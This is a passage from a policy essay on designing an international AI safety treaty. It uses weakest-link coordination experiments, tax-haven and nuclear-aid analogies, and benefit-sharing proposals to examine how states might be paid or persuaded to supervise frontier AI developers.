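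With more players and the same payoffs, contributing requires much more trust. If success depends on 15 others and each is 95 per cent reliable, the chance that all will contribute is only 46 per cent, so a cautious player would hold back. Among 192 states, a cautious state would contribute only if each of the others were more than 99.6 per cent reliable.

In an experiment published in 1990, the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had 107 people play such a game in seven groups of 14 to 16. In each round, the players secretly chose an effort level from 1 to 7. Everyone received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own. Each player earned $1.30 if all chose 7 and 70 cents if all chose 1. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

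In the first round, 33 people chose an effort of 7 and only two chose 1. But the lowest effort in every group soon fell to 1, and by the tenth round 77 of the 107 players chose 1. The players had the means to cooperate and would all have gained by it, so poverty and greed can't explain the result. When the researchers made effort free, nearly everyone chose 7, but most fell back to 1 once effort cost money again. Most pairs that stayed together, though, reached the highest effort.

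In 2006, Jordi Brandts and David Cooper tested whether higher rewards could raise effort in groups where it had already collapsed. Players in groups of four chose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. Each received 200 points, lost 5 for every unit of their own effort, and gained a bonus for every unit of the lowest effort in the group. With a bonus of 6, everyone earned 240 points if all chose full effort and 200 if all chose none, and effort in most groups fell towards zero. Brandts and Cooper then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14. Effort rose, but the large increases worked no better than the small one. Once a group had reached a high level of effort, reducing the bonus again lowered it little.

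The two experiments seem to give conflicting results about what happens when support ends. One possible reason is that players learn nothing about one another when effort is free, because even someone who distrusts the others loses nothing by choosing 7. In Brandts and Cooper's groups, high effort remained risky, so players learned that the others would take the risk. Their groups were also much smaller. For an AI treaty, this suggests paying part of the cost of new inspections and letting states see one another's results, so that they have reason to trust one another when the extra money stops.

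The number of states is a harder problem. Roberto Weber reported in 2006 that groups which began as pairs and slowly grew to twelve could sometimes maintain high effort, provided that newcomers knew the group's history, while groups that started with twelve players failed to do so. A treaty could likewise start with the few states where frontier developers work and admit others as they pass inspection. But reckless developers could move to the remaining states in the meantime.

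Distrust also matters less in AI than in these games, because a state's precautions usually still do some good even if another state fails. Where separate risks add up, supervising a developer at home reduces the danger whatever other governments do. The games better describe costly restraint, such as stopping a profitable project to honour a worldwide pause.

### When a state does better by not complying

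*Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* gives tax havens as an example of a weakest link, since measures against money laundering and tax evasion fail while some countries keep lax standards. Tax havens have the money to regulate banks, but their governments profit from lax standards, and support such as extra accountants wouldn't change that incentive.

Suppose a state earns $200 million a year by hosting a developer that wants to avoid safety rules, and supervising the developer properly would cost $20 million. If donors give the state $20 million unconditionally, it can keep both the money and the developer. If they pay only when it complies, the grant covers the cost of supervision, but the state still loses the $200 million by complying. So the state has to receive something else that it would lose by cheating.

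Suppose the treaty also offers access to advanced AI worth $300 million a year. If inspectors always notice a breach, the state gets $300 million by complying and $220 million by cheating, from the developer's payments and the grant. But if inspectors notice only half of all breaches, cheating is worth $370 million on average. The treaty would then need better inspectors, a longer exclusion for cheats, or benefits worth more than $440 million.

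Withdrawing the wrong kind of help can hurt the donor. Jayaraman and Kanbur point out that tying aid to a purpose requires penalties for misusing it, and that a donor who cares about the recipient may be unwilling to impose them, a problem known as the Samaritan's dilemma. They suspect that self-interest makes the problem worse. If one country's failure endangers everybody, cutting aid for its inspectors endangers the donor too. A treaty should therefore continue to fund safety work in a state that breaks the rules, preferably in kind, and withdraw benefits that don't affect safety, such as cheap computing power.

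A state may also hold back because it would lose by cooperating while others gained. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories after learning that a foreign company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine, which Indonesians would probably have been unable to afford. In 2011 WHO's members agreed on a system in which companies that use the shared viruses contribute money and promise part of their products. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, many governments banned travellers from southern Africa within days. Indonesia wanted a share of the benefits and South Africa needed protection from being punished for reporting, but neither needed a lighter duty to share what it knew. A government that reports an AI accident might similarly need a guarantee that other countries won't shut out its companies.

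### What states might receive

Proposals for sharing the benefits of AI describe what to share in more detail than what a state must do in return. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, suggest a general treaty with separate protocols. One could cover access to AI, another could subsidise the use of advanced AI to produce vaccines and green technologies, and a third could distribute income. They note that 37 per cent of people in Africa use the internet, compared with up to 91 per cent in Europe, so access to a model may be of little use without electricity, connections and training.

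The proposed safety protocol would leave low-risk AI alone, license riskier systems under common standards, confine the most dangerous permitted work to an international laboratory, and prohibit systems of extreme risk until adequate safeguards existed. A core group could adopt it first, but it is meant to apply to every state eventually. Because safety and access to benefits would have separate protocols, a dispute over money need not delay the safety rules. However, the treaty would have to prevent states from joining the access protocol while refusing the safety protocol, or the benefits would give them no reason to comply with the safety rules.

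Money might come from the Windfall Clause, an earlier proposal in which AI companies promise to donate profits above a very high level, such as 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that people are more likely to accept and honour such promises made before anyone has earned the money. But 1 per cent of world output is over $1 trillion, far above any company's annual profit so far. Such a clause couldn't pay for inspectors now, and a government asked to give up $200 million this year might not accept a share of profits that may never exist in return.

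Other proposals offer benefits sooner. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Claire Dennis and colleagues, 2025) covers sharing computing power and other resources, access to finished AI systems, and the proceeds from AI. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier developers, share benefits with states that join them, and keep advanced chips from states that don't. His proposal is close to the conditional bargain needed for unwilling states. But the leading states would decide who qualified, and a government excluded for political reasons might then give up on the safety rules.

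The UN has provided a forum where states could strike such a bargain, but they haven't yet done so. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The result was an 18-page summary by the two chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published on 8 September. Neither the dialogue nor the summary obliges any state to fund a regulator or inspect a data centre. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) reports that the next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is expected to work towards common understandings on priority areas.

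Governments' priorities suggest that they would be interested in accepting safety duties in exchange for support. Before the meeting, the UN received more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. EJIL: Talk! describes universal access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, as the one recurring theme that could deliver commitments. It found that the statements offered very little on which forum should keep AI development from threatening peace or security. Later in July, the chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) in Shanghai also called for capacity-building to have a prominent place in AI governance. If rich states provided this support without asking for safety duties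 in return, they would lose their best means of persuading unwilling governments to accept those duties.

### Whether shared technology would spread the danger

Helping a state use a technology can also make it easier for that state to misuse it. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use the reactor peacefully. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from that reactor. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, although some may have sought the help because they already wanted weapons.

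The risk in AI depends on what changes hands.

| Benefit | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Could it help a state host a dangerous project? |
|---|---|---|
| Training and tools for regulators | Only future help | Hardly |
| Use of a model that runs on the supplier's computers | Yes, at once | A little, through misuse that the supplier misses |
| Rented computing power abroad | Yes, at once | Yes, unless the supplier monitors large jobs |
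| Chips delivered to the state | Not easily | Yes |
| Copies of a powerful model | No | Yes, and others could copy them |
| A share of revenue | Only future payments | Indirectly, since money buys chips |

At the speeds used earlier, a state given 1,000 H100 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about four months. That run would reach the EU's threshold, and the state's regulator might be a few months old. A supplier could instead give the state access to the same number of chips in a monitored data centre abroad, and stop any run that broke the rules.

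Benefits that the supplier can withdraw are thus safer to share and easier to make conditional. But recipients like them less, because a foreign government could cut them off, as with early access to cyber models. An international body could reduce this worry by deciding, under published rules, when a supplier may cut a state off. States that want technology they control could still receive smaller models, local data and trained staff, which do little to help a state start a frontier project.

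The Shanghai statement favours open-source AI as a way to include more countries, and calls for developing it responsibly. Open models free recipients from depending on the developer, but the developer can't take them back, so access to them can't be used to reward compliance with a safety rule. Publication is harmless enough for a translation model, but it would create the weakest-link problem the treaty was meant to solve if the model could help design a pathogen.

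### Whether payment would reward threats

If the result depends on every state, each has a reason to ask for more. Suppose full compliance with a treaty would be worth $10 billion to the world and ten states have yet to join. Any of them could ruin the result by staying out, so each might demand $2 billion to join. Together they would be asking for $20 billion, twice what the treaty is worth.

Payment can encourage the harm it is meant to stop. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories could earn credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as waste when they make a refrigerant. The credits were worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported in 2015 that plants in Russia had produced much more waste gas once they could earn the credits. A government might likewise announce a risky AI project in the hope that others would pay it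 to cancel.

Such a payment delayed North Korea's nuclear weapons programme but didn't end it. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its known plutonium programme and admitted inspectors in return for fuel oil and the promise of two civilian reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years, which was a valuable delay, but it broke down after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had watched only the sites they knew about, and North Korea had learned that a weapons programme could win concessions.

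A treaty can limit these incentives by basing payments on what a duty costs a state to carry out, rather than on how dangerous the state's refusal would be. The Montreal Protocol's fund did this by covering the agreed extra costs of compliance. An AI fund could use a published formula based on a state's income and the work its regulator has to do, so threatening to host a reckless developer would not raise the payment. It could also refuse to pay for closing any project that began after a fixed date. The trade restrictions discussed earlier would weaken the threat further.

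No formula removes the problem entirely. A state that already has a capable developer would give up more by accepting the duty than Fiji would, and may not join for the same payment. Indonesia also got a better system for sharing vaccines partly because it had refused to share its viruses, and its complaint was reasonable. Some states that hold out will have a fair claim and others will be exploiting their position, and negotiators often can't tell them apart. But they can settle the size of a state's payment and its share of benefits without bargaining over whether it has to stop a dangerous project.
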